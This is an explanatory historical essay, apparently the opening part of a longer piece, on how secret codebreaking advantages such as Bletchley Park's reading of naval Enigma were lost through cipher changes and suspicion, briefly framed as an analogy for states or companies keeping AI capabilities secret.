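# How secret codebreaking advantages were lost through cipher changes, leaks and spies, and what this suggests about secret AI capabilities

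## What a codebreaking advantage depends on

A codebreaking advantage is the ability of one state to read a rival's protected messages without the rival knowing. It comes from signals intelligence, the gathering of information by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Governments prize it because it lets them see what the rival's officials write to one another. The US Navy captain Esmond Smith called it "an intelligence source of unparalleled accuracy and utility" in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997). Britain and the United States held such advantages over Germany and Japan in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union held one over the US Navy from 1967 to 1984. How long an advantage lasts depends a good deal on the rival, who can end it by changing a cipher, sometimes without knowing that its messages were being read. A state or company that keeps a powerful AI system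 secret is in a partly comparable position, and decades of declassified codebreaking records show how secret leads have ended.

### Codebooks, machines and keys

A codebook lists a group of digits or letters for each common word or phrase. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Enigma and the U-boat War* describes the short-signal book that German submarines carried in the Second World War, in which UGKU might stand for contact with a convoy and HKJL for an enemy aircraft. Anyone with a copy of a codebook can read a message that has no other protection, and enemies sometimes obtain copies. In August 1914 the German cruiser *Magdeburg* ran onto a reef in the Baltic, and Russian sailors found a naval codebook in the captain's cabin. According to the US Department of Defense's *The Sting*, the Russian naval attaché in London had told Winston Churchill about it by 6 September.

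Careful users therefore put a cipher on top of the code. A cipher alters the letters or digits themselves according to a key, which is a setting that can be changed. The sender needs the key to turn a message into ciphertext, and the receiver needs it to turn the ciphertext back.

The German armed forces used a cipher machine called Enigma. Its central part was the rotor, a wheel with twenty-six electrical contacts on each face and wires between them that scrambled the letters of the alphabet. A single stationary rotor gives little protection because it always replaces a given letter with the same one, so a codebreaker can attack it by counting letters. *German Cipher Machines of World War II* (Mowry, 2003) gives an example in which such a rotor turns ROOSEVELT into SMMGZCZDT, with both Os becoming M and both Es becoming Z. Enigma had three rotors. The right-hand one moved a step with every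 keystroke and occasionally moved its neighbour, so the substitution changed with each letter and ran for nearly 17,000 letters before it repeated. A reflector at the end sent the current back through the rotors by a different path, and a plugboard on the front swapped pairs of letters.

Two Enigma operators could read each other's messages only if they had set up their machines identically. A printed key list, issued to all users of the system, specified each day's rotors, their order, the position of the adjustable ring on each rotor, and the letters to join on the plugboard. The operator then chose a new starting position for every message. In the 1930s, the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors, with help from documents that a German traitor had sold to the French, and a radio company built copies of the machine for the Polish cipher bureau. But a copy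 alone was not enough to read messages (Wilcox, 2024, *Solving the Enigma*). The Poles still had to find the rotors' starting position for each message, out of 17,576 possibilities.

One way to find settings was to use a crib, plain text that codebreakers knew or guessed was behind a piece of ciphertext. A German weather station on the Bay of Biscay supplied a good one by opening its report with the same words at seven o'clock every evening. Codebreakers could rule out some positions for a crib because Enigma never turned a letter into itself. In Wilcox's worked example, the guessed text begins MARKWORTH, the name of a U-boat commander, and the intercepted ciphertext begins VWHCDIUGH. The ninth letter of both is H, so the guessed text cannot start at the beginning of the ciphertext. It fits five places further along, where no letter lines up with itself. The bombe, an electromechanical machine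 that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed for Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, then ran through the rotor settings and eliminated those that could not turn the crib into the ciphertext.

### The one-time pad, and what happens when a page serves twice

A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that a clerk adds to a message and uses only once. The American codebreaker Cecil Phillips describes the Soviet procedure in Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996). The clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, wrote down its four-digit number, and added the next digits from the pad one at a time without carrying, so 7 plus 6 gave 3. The receiver had the same page and subtracted its digits.

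Computing power does not help a codebreaker read a message enciphered with a one-time pad page that is used only once. Some key will decrypt the ciphertext to any given message of the same length, so a codebreaker who tried all the keys would get all the possible messages and could not tell which one was sent. In *One-time Pad (OTP)*, Christensen (2005) gives the example of the ciphertext MRV, which could stand for any three-letter word.

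The protection disappears if two messages use the same pad page. In an invented example, the codebook has 3172 for "meeting", 8046 for "cancelled", 5590 for "agent" and 1283 for "arrived", and the pad page starts 7465 2918.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Message A, "meeting cancelled" | 3172 | 8046 |
| Pad page | 7465 | 2918 |
| Ciphertext A | 0537 | 0954 |
| Message B, "agent arrived" | 5590 | 1283 |
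| Same pad page | 7465 | 2918 |
| Ciphertext B | 2955 | 3191 |
| Ciphertext A minus ciphertext B | 8682 | 7863 |
| Message A minus message B | 8682 | 7863 |

An eavesdropper has only the two ciphertexts, and subtracts one from the other digit by digit, adding ten to a digit where necessary. The last two rows agree because (A + pad) − (B + pad) = A − B. The subtraction cancels the random digits, which were all that protected the messages, and leaves the difference between two ordinary coded messages. The codebreaker can test guesses against this difference. Suppose message B begins with "agent". Adding its code number, 5590, to the difference, 8682, gives 3172, "meeting", which makes sense. A wrong guess such as 4321 gives 2903, which may well not be in the codebook. The right guess also reveals the pad, because subtracting 5590 from B's ciphertext, 2955, gives 7465.

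The example is easier than most real cases because it assumes that the codebreaker has a copy of the codebook and two messages already known to share a page. The Americans who attacked Soviet telegrams in the 1940s started with neither, although a Soviet printing centre had duplicated pad pages. Hatch (2022) notes in *Venona* that double use did not by itself ensure that they could recover a message. The rule against reuse is as old as the method. Frank Miller, a Sacramento banker who devised an early version for telegrams, wrote that a used number "must be erased from the list" (reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Matt Blaze on OTP Radio Stations*). Reuse has since occurred in the encryption of computer networks, according to Cryptosmith's *Stream Cipher Reuse*.

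### Two conditions

A codebreaking advantage lasts as long as the codebreaker can intercept and read a rival's messages, and the rival keeps using its encryption system because it believes the system is secure. A rival that knew its messages were being read could keep using the system to send false information.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. In 1938 the Poles were finding Enigma settings in two hours or less, partly with a machine of Rejewski's design called the bomba, a forerunner of the British bombe. German operators then had three rotors, which they could arrange in six orders (3 × 2 × 1). The Germans later issued two more, and three rotors chosen from five could be arranged in sixty orders (5 × 4 × 3), so the Poles needed ten times the machinery. Rejewski worked out the wiring of the new rotors as well, but the cipher bureau could not cope with the number of combinations,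 and the Poles lost their advantage even though the Germans still trusted Enigma.

The supply of intercepts can also dry up. In late 1948 Soviet headquarters in Germany and Austria stopped using ultrahigh-frequency radio to reach Moscow and moved to land lines, as CrimeReads describes, and a listening post picks up nothing from a buried cable. (If the radio messages continue in a cipher that nobody can read, there is still traffic analysis, which means learning from who sends messages to whom, when and from where.)

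Codebreakers can also lose an advantage when a rival changes its codes, even if their own skill has not declined. In San Francisco on 28 May 1941, a US customs inspector, George Muller, boarded the Japanese tanker *Nisshin Maru* on the pretext of a search for narcotics and took a codebook from the radio operator by force. The US Navy's codebreakers were already reading the codes in it. The Japanese consul protested and advised his government to stop using the codes at once, and Tokyo replaced the book, according to Station HYPO's *Japanese Maritime Codebook 1941* (2026). The Americans now had the original codebook but could not use it to read new messages. A rival can also realize that its codes have been broken without such an obvious sign. Smith writes that during the war the British deduced that the Germans were reading their naval messages and brought in a better cipher.

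General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, feared that almost any suspicion would be enough to end a codebreaking advantage. On 27 September 1944 he wrote to Thomas Dewey, a presidential candidate, to ask him to keep American codebreaking out of the campaign's arguments over Pearl Harbor. In the letter, which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has since declassified, he warned that the source would be "wiped out almost in an instant". Marshall was arguing for silence, but his letter also contains some evidence that a source could survive a public hint. He complained that a recent speech in Congress would "clearly" suggest to the Japanese that Americans were reading their codes, yet the messages of Baron Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin, were still readable and were still his main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. Hatch's *Baron Oshima's Contributions* recounts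 that Oshima died in 1975 without learning that Washington and London had read his reports.

### Three kinds of loss

Codebreakers may lose a single source, meaning one code or the traffic of one network. Marshall wrote to Dewey that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American spy agency, had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling Marshall, and that Japan had responded by changing its military attaché code all over the world. (According to HistoryNet, the agency had instead recruited a local man who worked in the embassy as a messenger.) More than a year later, the Americans had not broken the new code. They had lost a valuable source on Europe, but they could still read Oshima's reports, which were sent in a different system.

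Losing a method that worked on many sources does more damage. Early in the war, Enigma operators indicated a message's starting position by choosing three letters and typing them twice, so LER was typed as LERLER and might come out as KOSRLB. Codebreakers therefore knew that the first and fourth letters of the group stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. The bomba could exploit this repetition on any network that followed the procedure. On 1 May 1940 the Germans, who had noticed the weakness, dropped the doubling on most of their radio networks, which made the bomba useless, as Crypto Museum explains. Codebreakers expect keys to change daily and use a working method to find the new ones, but this change took away the method itself. Turing had foreseen something like this and built the British bombe around cribs because the Germans could so easily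 change their indicators.

Losing secrecy matters less once the codebreaking itself is over. F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer, published the story of Bletchley Park in 1974, well before the United States had planned to release it. By then there was no German wartime traffic left to lose, though such a book may still lead other governments to examine their own ciphers more closely. A rival's discovery can also come too late to undo much of the advantage. Phillips writes that by the time Moscow saw the consequences of its duplicated pads, its clerks had already used most of the pages. A new cipher does not protect telegrams that another government has already intercepted and kept.

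### Half-life, and the routes to loss

The holder of a secret advantage cannot know when it will end, so it makes sense to describe how long it may last in terms of probability. The half-life of a secret advantage is the time after which it has a 50 per cent chance of having been lost. If a state held a hundred similar advantages with a half-life of four years, it could expect to have about fifty left at the end of the fourth year, though it could not know in advance which ones. How many of those would last to the end of the eighth year depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an advantage still held is lost. This rate may rise or fall with age, so the state should not assume that all fifty will be gone by then.

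Peter Swire, who had served on a group reviewing US intelligence practices, applied the term "half-life" to government secrets in 2015, in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*. American classification rules assume that secrets will keep for decades, often 25 years or more, but Swire argued that many now come out far sooner because computing is cheap and publishing is easy, technical staff feel little loyalty to secret agencies, and signals intelligence agencies now break into systems that ordinary citizens also use. This is plausible, but his evidence is a series of well-known breaches, including the theft of personnel records on 22 million people from a US government office, and he does not estimate the half-life then or now. He is also concerned with how long a secret stays hidden, which is slightly different from how long a codebreaking advantage lasts. The Polish advantage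 collapsed while it was still secret, so an advantage can have a much shorter half-life than the secret of its existence.

A codebreaking advantage can be lost in five main ways. A rival that suspects nothing may improve its ciphers for unrelated reasons. A spy among the codebreakers may tell the rival which of its systems they can read. An advantage that depends on stolen keys ends when the victim catches the spy selling them. A politician, a newspaper or a former employee may make the success public. Or somebody else may independently discover the same weakness and repair it, publish it or use it.

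## A cipher upgrade by an unsuspecting enemy: the naval Enigma blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the German navy introduced a new Enigma machine for its Atlantic submarines, the U-boats, and Bletchley Park could not regularly read their messages again until 13 December. The Germans had not discovered that the British were reading the messages, and most of them already thought the cipher was safe when they strengthened it. The British called the new cipher Shark, and historians call these ten and a half months the Shark blackout.

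### How Bletchley Park read the U-boats in 1941

Hut 8, the section of Bletchley Park where Turing worked, attacked naval Enigma. The German navy used the machine more carefully than the army and air force. Its operators took their starting positions from a book, so they could not choose easily guessed ones. They also used three rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 336 possible orders (8 × 7 × 6), compared with 60 for the other services.

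In May and June 1941 the Royal Navy captured two German weather ships, the *München* and the *Lauenburg*, to seize their key lists. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* describes how Hut 8 used these lists to read the main naval cipher, which the British called Dolphin, without delay in June and July. By August Hut 8 had learned enough to find the settings itself. The Admiralty could then send convoys around the twenty or so U-boats in the North Atlantic.

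Bombes were scarce, and Hut 8 coped partly by using Banburismus, a statistical method of Turing's. Hut 8 compared messages from the same day to work out which rotors were in the right-hand and middle positions. According to *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008), this cut the number of rotor orders that the bombes had to test from 336 to between 3 and 60, if Hut 8 had at least 300 or so messages.

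The bombes also needed cribs, many of which came from weather reports. A U-boat's operator shortened each report with the *Wetterkurzschlüssel*, or short weather book, which gave a letter for each observation, and then enciphered the letters on Enigma. A shore station deciphered the report and passed it to German meteorologists, who broadcast the readings again in a weaker cipher. Bletchley's weather section had been breaking that cipher since February 1941, so Hut 8 could take the readings from the broadcast, encode them with the *München*'s copy of the short weather book, and recover the letters the U-boat's operator had typed.

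### Three changes within a fortnight

On 20 January 1942 the German navy replaced the short weather book with a second edition. Hut 8 could still find out what weather a U-boat had reported, but no longer knew which letters the new book used for it.

On 1 February the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to a separate key, which the Germans called Triton and the British called Shark. Hut 8 continued to break Dolphin, but Dolphin's daily settings did not help it break Shark.

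The new machine, the M4, came into full use on the same day. Its makers had halved the width of the reflector and fitted a thin fourth rotor, called Beta, into the space. The operator could set Beta to any of its twenty-six positions, but he could not swap it with the other eight rotors, and it did not turn as he typed. Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* compares the arrangement to a selector for twenty-six different reflectors. With Beta set to A, it and the thin reflector together behaved exactly like the old reflector, so an M4 could exchange messages with a three-rotor machine. The navy needed this setting because it could not equip everybody at once. It had probably been handing out M4s since about May 1941, and until February 1942 the U-boats used them with Beta at A.

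Crypto Museum also states that Bletchley had no advance warning of the change. This is hard to reconcile with Erskine's account, which draws on Hut 8's own internal histories and dates the recovery of the new rotor's wiring to December 1941. German mistakes had revealed the wiring. Sale, in *The Doldrums Again*, quotes two signals from 17 December. In the first, the U-boat command's radio station announced that an earlier message was wrongly enciphered, and repeated its contents. Less than two hours later, an operator explained that the faulty message would decipher "with setting B". Somebody had apparently left the fourth rotor one place away from neutral. The codebreakers now had both the plain text of a message and the same message enciphered through the new rotor.

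So Hut 8 knew how the M4 was built before the U-boats began using it regularly, but it still had to find each day's settings.

### What the fourth rotor did to the search

A run on a three-rotor bombe tested one rotor order with one reflector. Since Beta gave the M4 the equivalent of twenty-six reflectors, each rotor order now needed twenty-six runs. (It would have been worse if the Germans had made the fourth rotor interchangeable with the others, because four rotors from nine can go into a machine in 3,024 orders.)

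The codebreakers' work grew by a factor of 26 during the blackout, when the navy had only one thin rotor, Beta, and one thin reflector in use. Erskine dates the first use of a second thin rotor, Gamma, and a second reflector to 1 July 1943. Some accounts use a factor of 104, which is 26 multiplied by the four possible pairs of rotor and reflector, and Sale's *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals* applies it to February 1942. Even after July 1943, the factor of 104 applied only until the codebreakers had identified the pair in use, which stayed in the machines for a month.

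Erskine estimates that a bombe in 1941 completed about fifty runs a day. In early December 1941, Bletchley had sixteen bombes, four of them out of order, and also needed them for army and air force Enigma. The table shows how long a complete search would have taken at that rate if all sixteen had been working and used for nothing else.

| Machine and what is unknown | Runs | One bombe | Sixteen bombes |
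|---|---|---|---|
| Three rotors from eight | 336 | 6.7 days | 10 hours |
| M4, position of the fourth rotor unknown (× 26) | 8,736 | 175 days | 11 days |
| M4, rotor and reflector pair also unknown (× 104) | 34,944 | 699 days | 44 days |

The navy changed its rotor order every two days, so with each search taking eleven days, Hut 8 would have fallen steadily further behind. But German rules required at least one of the three main rotors to be one of the navy's own, numbers VI to VIII, which ruled out 60 of the 336 orders. Sale thinks the codebreakers' knowledge of German habits might have brought the number below a hundred. Testing a hundred orders would have meant 2,600 runs, or a little over three days on all sixteen bombes. The search would have been slow and used a great deal of bombe time, but Hut 8 might have read an occasional day's traffic this way.

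Banburismus could not shorten the list any further. The fourth rotor spread a day's messages over 26 times as many positions, so the method would have needed about 7,800 messages a day (26 × 300). No M4 cipher ever carried close to that many.

All these calculations assume that Hut 8 had a crib to run. After the weather book changed on 20 January, it had hardly any for the U-boats, so the number of bombes did not matter much. The new weather book was probably the most damaging of the three changes. The weather reports that U-boats sent in 1942 turned out to be enciphered in three-rotor mode, which the existing bombes could handle, so if Hut 8 had had the new edition, it might have been reading Shark again within weeks.

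The British could have tried to steal a copy, as they had from the weather ships. Erskine writes that they apparently decided against a special operation because a suspicious German navy might also have changed Dolphin, which Hut 8 could still read.

### The books from U-559

On 30 October 1942 a long attack by British ships and aircraft forced U-559 to the surface about sixty miles north-east of Port Said. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier of the destroyer HMS *Petard* went aboard and passed documents up to Tommy Brown, a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant. Fasson and Grazier went below again for a piece of equipment, almost certainly an M4, and drowned when the submarine suddenly sank. Hut 8 did not need an M4, because it had known the machine's wiring for ten months, but the Admiralty had ordered its crews to make every effort to capture one.

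The documents included the second edition of the short weather book and another codebook for short signals about convoys and other sightings. They took until 24 November to reach Hut 8, and Erskine could not find out why.

Hut 8 could make weather cribs again, but it did not know the position of the fourth rotor when U-boats enciphered their reports. After hundreds of bombe runs, it found that the rotor was in the neutral position. Sale explains that only the U-boats and the naval high command had four-rotor machines at this time, so a U-boat had to put its M4 into three-rotor mode for the weather service to decipher its reports. According to Erskine, searching sixty rotor orders therefore took 17 hours on a bombe instead of 442 (17 hours for each of the fourth rotor's 26 positions).

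Sale works through an example with a report of twelve code letters. The first went out unenciphered and told the receiver where to set the rotors. The other eleven lined up with the ciphertext like this:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | KQJ | MUAU | JSEL |
| Crib | ZYR | QSOV | KVQM |

In the middle group, U stands over S and, two places later, over V. In the last group, S stands over V. The three letters form a closed loop, and because Enigma worked the same in both directions, the right setting had to link S to U, U to V and V to S at those places. A loop like this, with a few more letters joined to it, let the bombe reject nearly all wrong settings. Even so, Sale's example leaves about ten false results for every rotor order, and he had to try more than fifty starting positions to get a crib that good. Bletchley also depended on direction-finding stations locating the U-boat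 correctly and on the U-boat's operator encoding his weather report without mistakes, which he often failed to do.

Once codebreakers had used a weather report to work out the day's rotor order and plugboard, the fourth rotor added little difficulty to reading the rest of the day's messages, since it had only twenty-six possible positions. On 13 December Hut 8 sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen Atlantic U-boats. Heriot-Watt University's *Break of Naval Enigma* dates those positions to 5–7 December, so this first intelligence was about a week old.

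(Accounts differ on how long the blackout lasted. Crypto Museum gives nine months. Hugh Alexander, who was head of Hut 8 at the time, put the end at 7 November, but the books had not arrived by then, and Erskine suspects that he was thinking of the earliest day whose messages Hut 8 later went back and read.)

### Lost twice more in 1943

The new access was fragile because it depended on one codebook. When Hut 8 learned that a third edition of the short weather book would come into force on 10 March 1943, it warned the Admiralty that it might lose access "for some considerable period, perhaps extending to months", but it regained access in nine days.

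It used the other codebook from U-559. When a U-boat sighted a convoy it sent a signal of only twenty-two letters, too short, the Germans hoped, for the Allies to take a bearing on it. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, reconstructs the method:

1. A direction-finding station took a bearing on the signal all the same, and from this the British could tell which of their convoys the U-boat had seen.
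2. They knew where that convoy was, and its course and speed. They looked up the code groups for "convoy sighted", the two parts of the map reference, the direction and the speed, which gave them all but the last two letters, the U-boat's own identification.
3. The start of the message contained an indicator, and a captured list told them which rotor positions it stood for. They did not yet know the day's rotor order or ring settings, but they did know how far apart any two messages began.
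4. They wrote out several messages one under another, shifted by those distances, and looked for letter pairs that linked up. These links made a test for the bombe.

Changing the weather book could do little to stop the British using this crib, because they knew the content of the message from their own convoy. The sighting reports also went out in three-rotor mode. Hut 8 solved 90 of the 112 days up to the end of June, though not always promptly. The National Archives' *SHARK, U-boat cipher keys for Apr 12 broken*, a file sent to Churchill on 15 April, reports success with the keys of three days earlier, which was a quick result. Hut 8 did not break the messages of 2 June 1943 until June 1945.

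On 1 July 1943 the Germans introduced the Gamma rotor and its reflector. The codebreakers again had to work out the wiring, and they solved nothing until 19 July. British forces had already captured both parts in North Africa, but had not sent them to England because they thought Bletchley had all the rotors it needed.

The lasting solution was a bombe for four-rotor machines. The British had theirs in service in June 1943. The American version, designed by Joseph Desch of the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, followed in August (National Cryptologic Foundation, *On This Date in History* calendar, 2023). Some keys from July and August still took up to twenty-six days to break, but from September, nineteen months after the M4 came in, the Allies generally broke Shark within twenty-four hours. The US Navy had fifty of the machines running by mid-November and took over the work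 at the end of the year. Erskine thinks that without the material from U-559, the Allies could not have broken Shark before the four-rotor bombes arrived, and perhaps not even then, because these machines also needed cribs.

### How many ships did the blackout cost?

In November 1941, when the British were reading U-boat messages, U-boats sank about 60,000 tons of merchant shipping, the lowest monthly figure since May 1940. They sank about 535,000 tons in March 1942, 626,158 in June and about 748,000 in November, more than in any other month. These figures come from Bray's *Ultra in the Atlantic* (1994), an edited version of a history that the US Navy's codebreaking office wrote around the end of the war. Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007) lists 129 ships sunk in June, 136 in July and 117 in August.

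Germany had declared war on the United States in December 1941, and the U-boats had moved to the American coast, so the fourth rotor does not by itself explain the sinkings. Merchant ships there sailed alone because the Americans did not form convoys in the first six months of 1942, and Keegan attributes the sinkings to chance meetings rather than to either side's intelligence. Decrypts had saved ships in 1941 because the Admiralty could turn a convoy away from a waiting line of U-boats. They were much less useful for protecting ships sailing alone along a coast.

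The timing within the blackout also fits this explanation. American countermeasures briefly checked the U-boats in April, and shipping losses fell. When coastal convoys began, the U-boats moved to the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, where defences were weaker, and losses rose to a new record. Hut 8 could not read the U-boats' Enigma traffic in any of these months, so the blackout cannot explain the fall or the rise that followed.

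The number of U-boats also grew during the year, and Bray puts it at 60 to 65 in operation in June and an average of 90 in the Atlantic by November. The average boat therefore sank roughly 10,000 tons in June, and about 5,300 in November if one counts only the 481,000 tons sunk in the Atlantic. The two figures may not cover quite the same waters, but the difference is large. U-boats did far better against undefended ships in June than against defended ones in November, although Shark was equally secure in both months.

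Reading the U-boats' messages might still have saved some ships off America. Headquarters directed each boat and arranged its refuelling at sea by radio, and later in 1943 the US Navy used decrypts to find and sink the submarines that carried the fuel. But in early 1942 the Navy was short of the ships and aircraft it would have needed to do this. Even in the first five months of 1943, according to Bray, the Allies used decrypts mainly to divert convoys because they lacked the forces for a direct offensive.

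The blackout probably mattered more from late summer, when U-boats returned in strength to the mid-Atlantic and gathered in groups against convoys beyond the range of land-based aircraft. The obvious response was to route convoys around these groups, but the Admiralty had to do so without Shark decrypts. It is uncertain how many of the autumn's losses the blackout explains, partly because German codebreakers were reading the Allies' convoy cipher in the same months.

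Erskine judges that Shark decrypts probably helped save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943 alone. He does not show how he arrived at this figure, and he calls a similar estimate for late 1941 "over-simplistic". The American decryption record, which Bray reproduces, is another reason for caution. The Allies eventually read the messages for 28 days in January, but they read them within two days for only five of those days and within five days for seventeen, and a convoy has usually moved on by then. From December 1942 to mid-September 1943, they read the messages for 233 of 289 days, but within two days for only 61.

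Losses also did not follow the state of the codebreaking very closely after it resumed. The U-boats did badly in January and February 1943, when decrypts helped convoys avoid them, but had great success against convoys in March, even though the Allies eventually read 26 days of that month's traffic. Bray attributes part of this success to delays in decryption and to timely German intelligence. In April the Allies failed to read eleven days of traffic, but stronger escorts and aircraft were by then beating the U-boats even when they found a convoy, and in May Dönitz withdrew them from the North Atlantic. In July the Allies read only three days of traffic within five days of its transmission. This was close to another blackout, but it came too late to do the same harm.

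Keegan concludes that the Allies could have won the Battle of the Atlantic without codebreakers, though the codebreakers helped a good deal. He cites the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, or 0.6 per cent. The count is good evidence for the value of convoys but weaker evidence against the value of codebreaking, because the convoys that arrived safely include those that the Admiralty used decrypts to steer around U-boats.

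This evidence suggests that the blackout was a secondary cause of the shipping losses off America and a more serious cause of those in the autumn. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the tonnage lost because of the blackout in either period.

### Why Dönitz wanted a new machine

According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, poor results made Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspicious of Enigma, and he insisted on improving it even though the Abwehr, Germany's foreign intelligence service, assured him that nobody could break it.

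The dates suggest that this explanation is slightly incomplete. If the navy was already distributing M4s in about May 1941, it had decided to build them earlier, and before June 1941 Hut 8 read almost nothing in time for the Admiralty to use. British codebreaking therefore cannot have caused the disappointments that led to the design. But it may well have caused the ones that made Dönitz eager to start using the fourth rotor, since the U-boats' results declined in the second half of 1941, while Hut 8 was reading Dolphin. In that case, the British helped to end their own advantage by using it, even though Dönitz never learned what they were doing.

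The navy also left weaknesses that it would probably have fixed if it had believed that the British could find Enigma settings. It let U-boats send weather reports and convoy sightings with the fourth rotor at neutral, which removed the rotor's extra factor of 26 for exactly the messages whose contents the British could guess. U-boat headquarters kept transmitting detailed orders, and Bray observes that it never made the changes that might have defeated the codebreakers. The replacement of the short weather book, which hurt Hut 8 in 1942 and again in 1943, may have had nothing to do with Dönitz's suspicions. Navies reissue codebooks from time to time in case the enemy has captured one, as the British had.

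## Why the side being read often fails to notice

Between 1939 and 1944 the German armed forces investigated the security of Enigma at least five times. They found a good deal of evidence that the enemy knew too much, and they usually tightened their procedures afterwards, but they kept using the machine until the end of the war. This was partly because the Allies were careful with the intelligence they gained, and partly because of how the Germans investigated. The British make a useful comparison because they discovered that Germany was reading one of their ciphers during the same years.

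### The rules for using Ultra

Ultra was the codeword for intelligence from high-grade German ciphers, and Smith describes the rules that protected it at sea. Only a handful of senior naval officers were allowed to know the source. Any operation based on Ultra needed a cover story that gave another plausible way the Allies might have found the target. The British used one-time pads to encipher the Ultra they sent to commanders, because a German codebreaker who found the text of a German order inside a British message would have known at once that the British were reading German ciphers.

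The Allies often used aircraft to hide their codebreaking. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal article that the NSA declassified in 2007, explains that the Allies had planes sight U-boats before attacking them, so that the Germans had an ordinary explanation for the attack.

The Americans told fewer people than the British did. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's submarine tracking, writes in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) that only he, his deputy and an enlisted man who kept the files handled Ultra at headquarters, in a small locked room. Perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew the source existed, and the commanders at sea did not. Knowles's office used Ultra to hunt U-boats more directly than the British did, but he says it always had a sighting or a direction-finding bearing to back up the intelligence.

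These rules sometimes meant leaving a target alone. A longer version of Smith's article, which the U.S. Naval Institute published, quotes the naval writer John Winton's remark that "too much success could be disastrous". If the Allies sank too many U-boats at remote refuelling points, the Germans might change their ciphers. (Researchers have since put this trade-off into a formula.)

An American slip in March 1944 showed why the one-time pads mattered. A US commander in the South Atlantic took an estimate of a submarine's position from a report based on Ultra and sent it out in a cipher that the Germans could read. U-boat headquarters asked the captain of the submarine, U-843, whether anybody had seen him, and he answered that he knew of no Allied sighting. The Allies had got his position by reading a message he sent on 24 March. But a listening station could have taken a bearing on the same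 message, and headquarters had often warned its captains how good the Allies were at this. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a US Navy codebreakers' history, concludes that the Germans could not rule out direction-finding.

### The tankers in the Indian Ocean

The Allies caused the most serious German alarm of the war about U-boat ciphers by acting on decrypts. They sank two German tankers that refuelled U-boats in the Indian Ocean, the *Charlotte Schliemann* in February 1944 and the *Brake* on 12 March. The captain of U-532, who had been the last to see the *Schliemann*, was taking on supplies from the *Brake* when it was attacked. He radioed that the Allies had presumably been learning of these meetings systematically. The same evening, another U-boat surfaced at a rendezvous south of Cape Town and found a large oil slick where its partner should have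 been.

American codebreakers reviewed the 48 main U-boat rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944 and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. The Germans could put this pattern down to heavy Allied patrols in the Atlantic, but less easily in the southern Indian Ocean, where they had just lost two tankers in a month.

Within 48 hours headquarters was sending out emergency cipher instructions. It gave groups of U-boats special settings based on crew members' names, but identified the men only by service number so that nobody except their captains could work out the settings. It used these settings to distribute a new Enigma keyword.

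An officer opened a sealed envelope, found a keyword such as DANZIG, and used its letters to shift the day's settings from the printed key list. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so he added four to each rotor number, returning to one after eight, and the rotor order 2-7-5 became 6-3-1. Other letters of the word shifted the rings and the plugboard. This would have delayed an enemy who had stolen the key list, but only briefly, because he would have had just eight rotor orders and twenty-six plugboard arrangements to try. It did not hinder a bombe, because a bombe did not need the list.

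The German navy then held what the American history calls an exhaustive investigation. It examined its own radio transmissions near the rendezvous, the faint signals that U-boats' receivers gave off, and Allied radar. It apparently decided that the Allies could have found the tankers by direction-finding and analysis of the radio traffic alone. The Americans knew this because they were reading German naval attachés' messages.

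### Spies, radar and direction-finding

The Germans got their best evidence at the start of the war. After invading Poland in 1939, they found Polish decrypts of German messages, and captured Polish officers told them that Poland had broken Enigma. The officers were too senior to know how, and the mathematicians who did know had escaped. The Germans did notice from captured papers that two mathematics students had been paid exceptionally large salaries. German cryptographers studied the machine again and correctly identified the doubled indicator as a weakness. They thought that exploiting it would require either a special machine or long work on punched-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had managed it. They tightened the indicator procedure, raised the number of plugboard connections from six to ten, and did not investigate further.

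Few people saw this evidence. The army officer who held the captured papers was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the armed forces' high command, and would not show them to him. Even after the war, Fenner would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded. According to Meyer, the navy apparently did not know about the Polish case at all.

The German navy had its own reasons for concern in 1941. Three U-boats were ambushed off the Cape Verde islands in September, according to The Few Good Men's *The Enigma Typewriter*. U-boats also kept missing convoys that German codebreakers had located accurately. Rohwer, the German contributor to the 1977 papers, calculated that U-boats intercepted only 4 per cent of North Atlantic convoys between June and August 1941, when the British were reading naval Enigma without delay. In the second half of 1942, during the Shark blackout,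 they intercepted 34 per cent, with few more boats than in late 1941.

*The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) reports that the navy's review of its cipher security that month found no problems. German officers thought spies in the French ports were watching the U-boats come and go, and that others might be working inside the navy. Dönitz increased security at the bases and told fewer people about operations. These were reasonable precautions, but a spy on the dockside could not have told the British where a line of U-boats would be waiting two weeks later.

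In early 1943 Dönitz asked again whether the Allies were reading his ciphers. For two and a half weeks in January his U-boats had found no convoys on the northern routes to Britain, and in February they mostly met convoys at the ends of their patrol lines, as if the ships were going round them. Allied destroyers had also turned up at a refuelling point far from any base. German codebreakers were reading Allied reports of U-boat positions, and these were often right.

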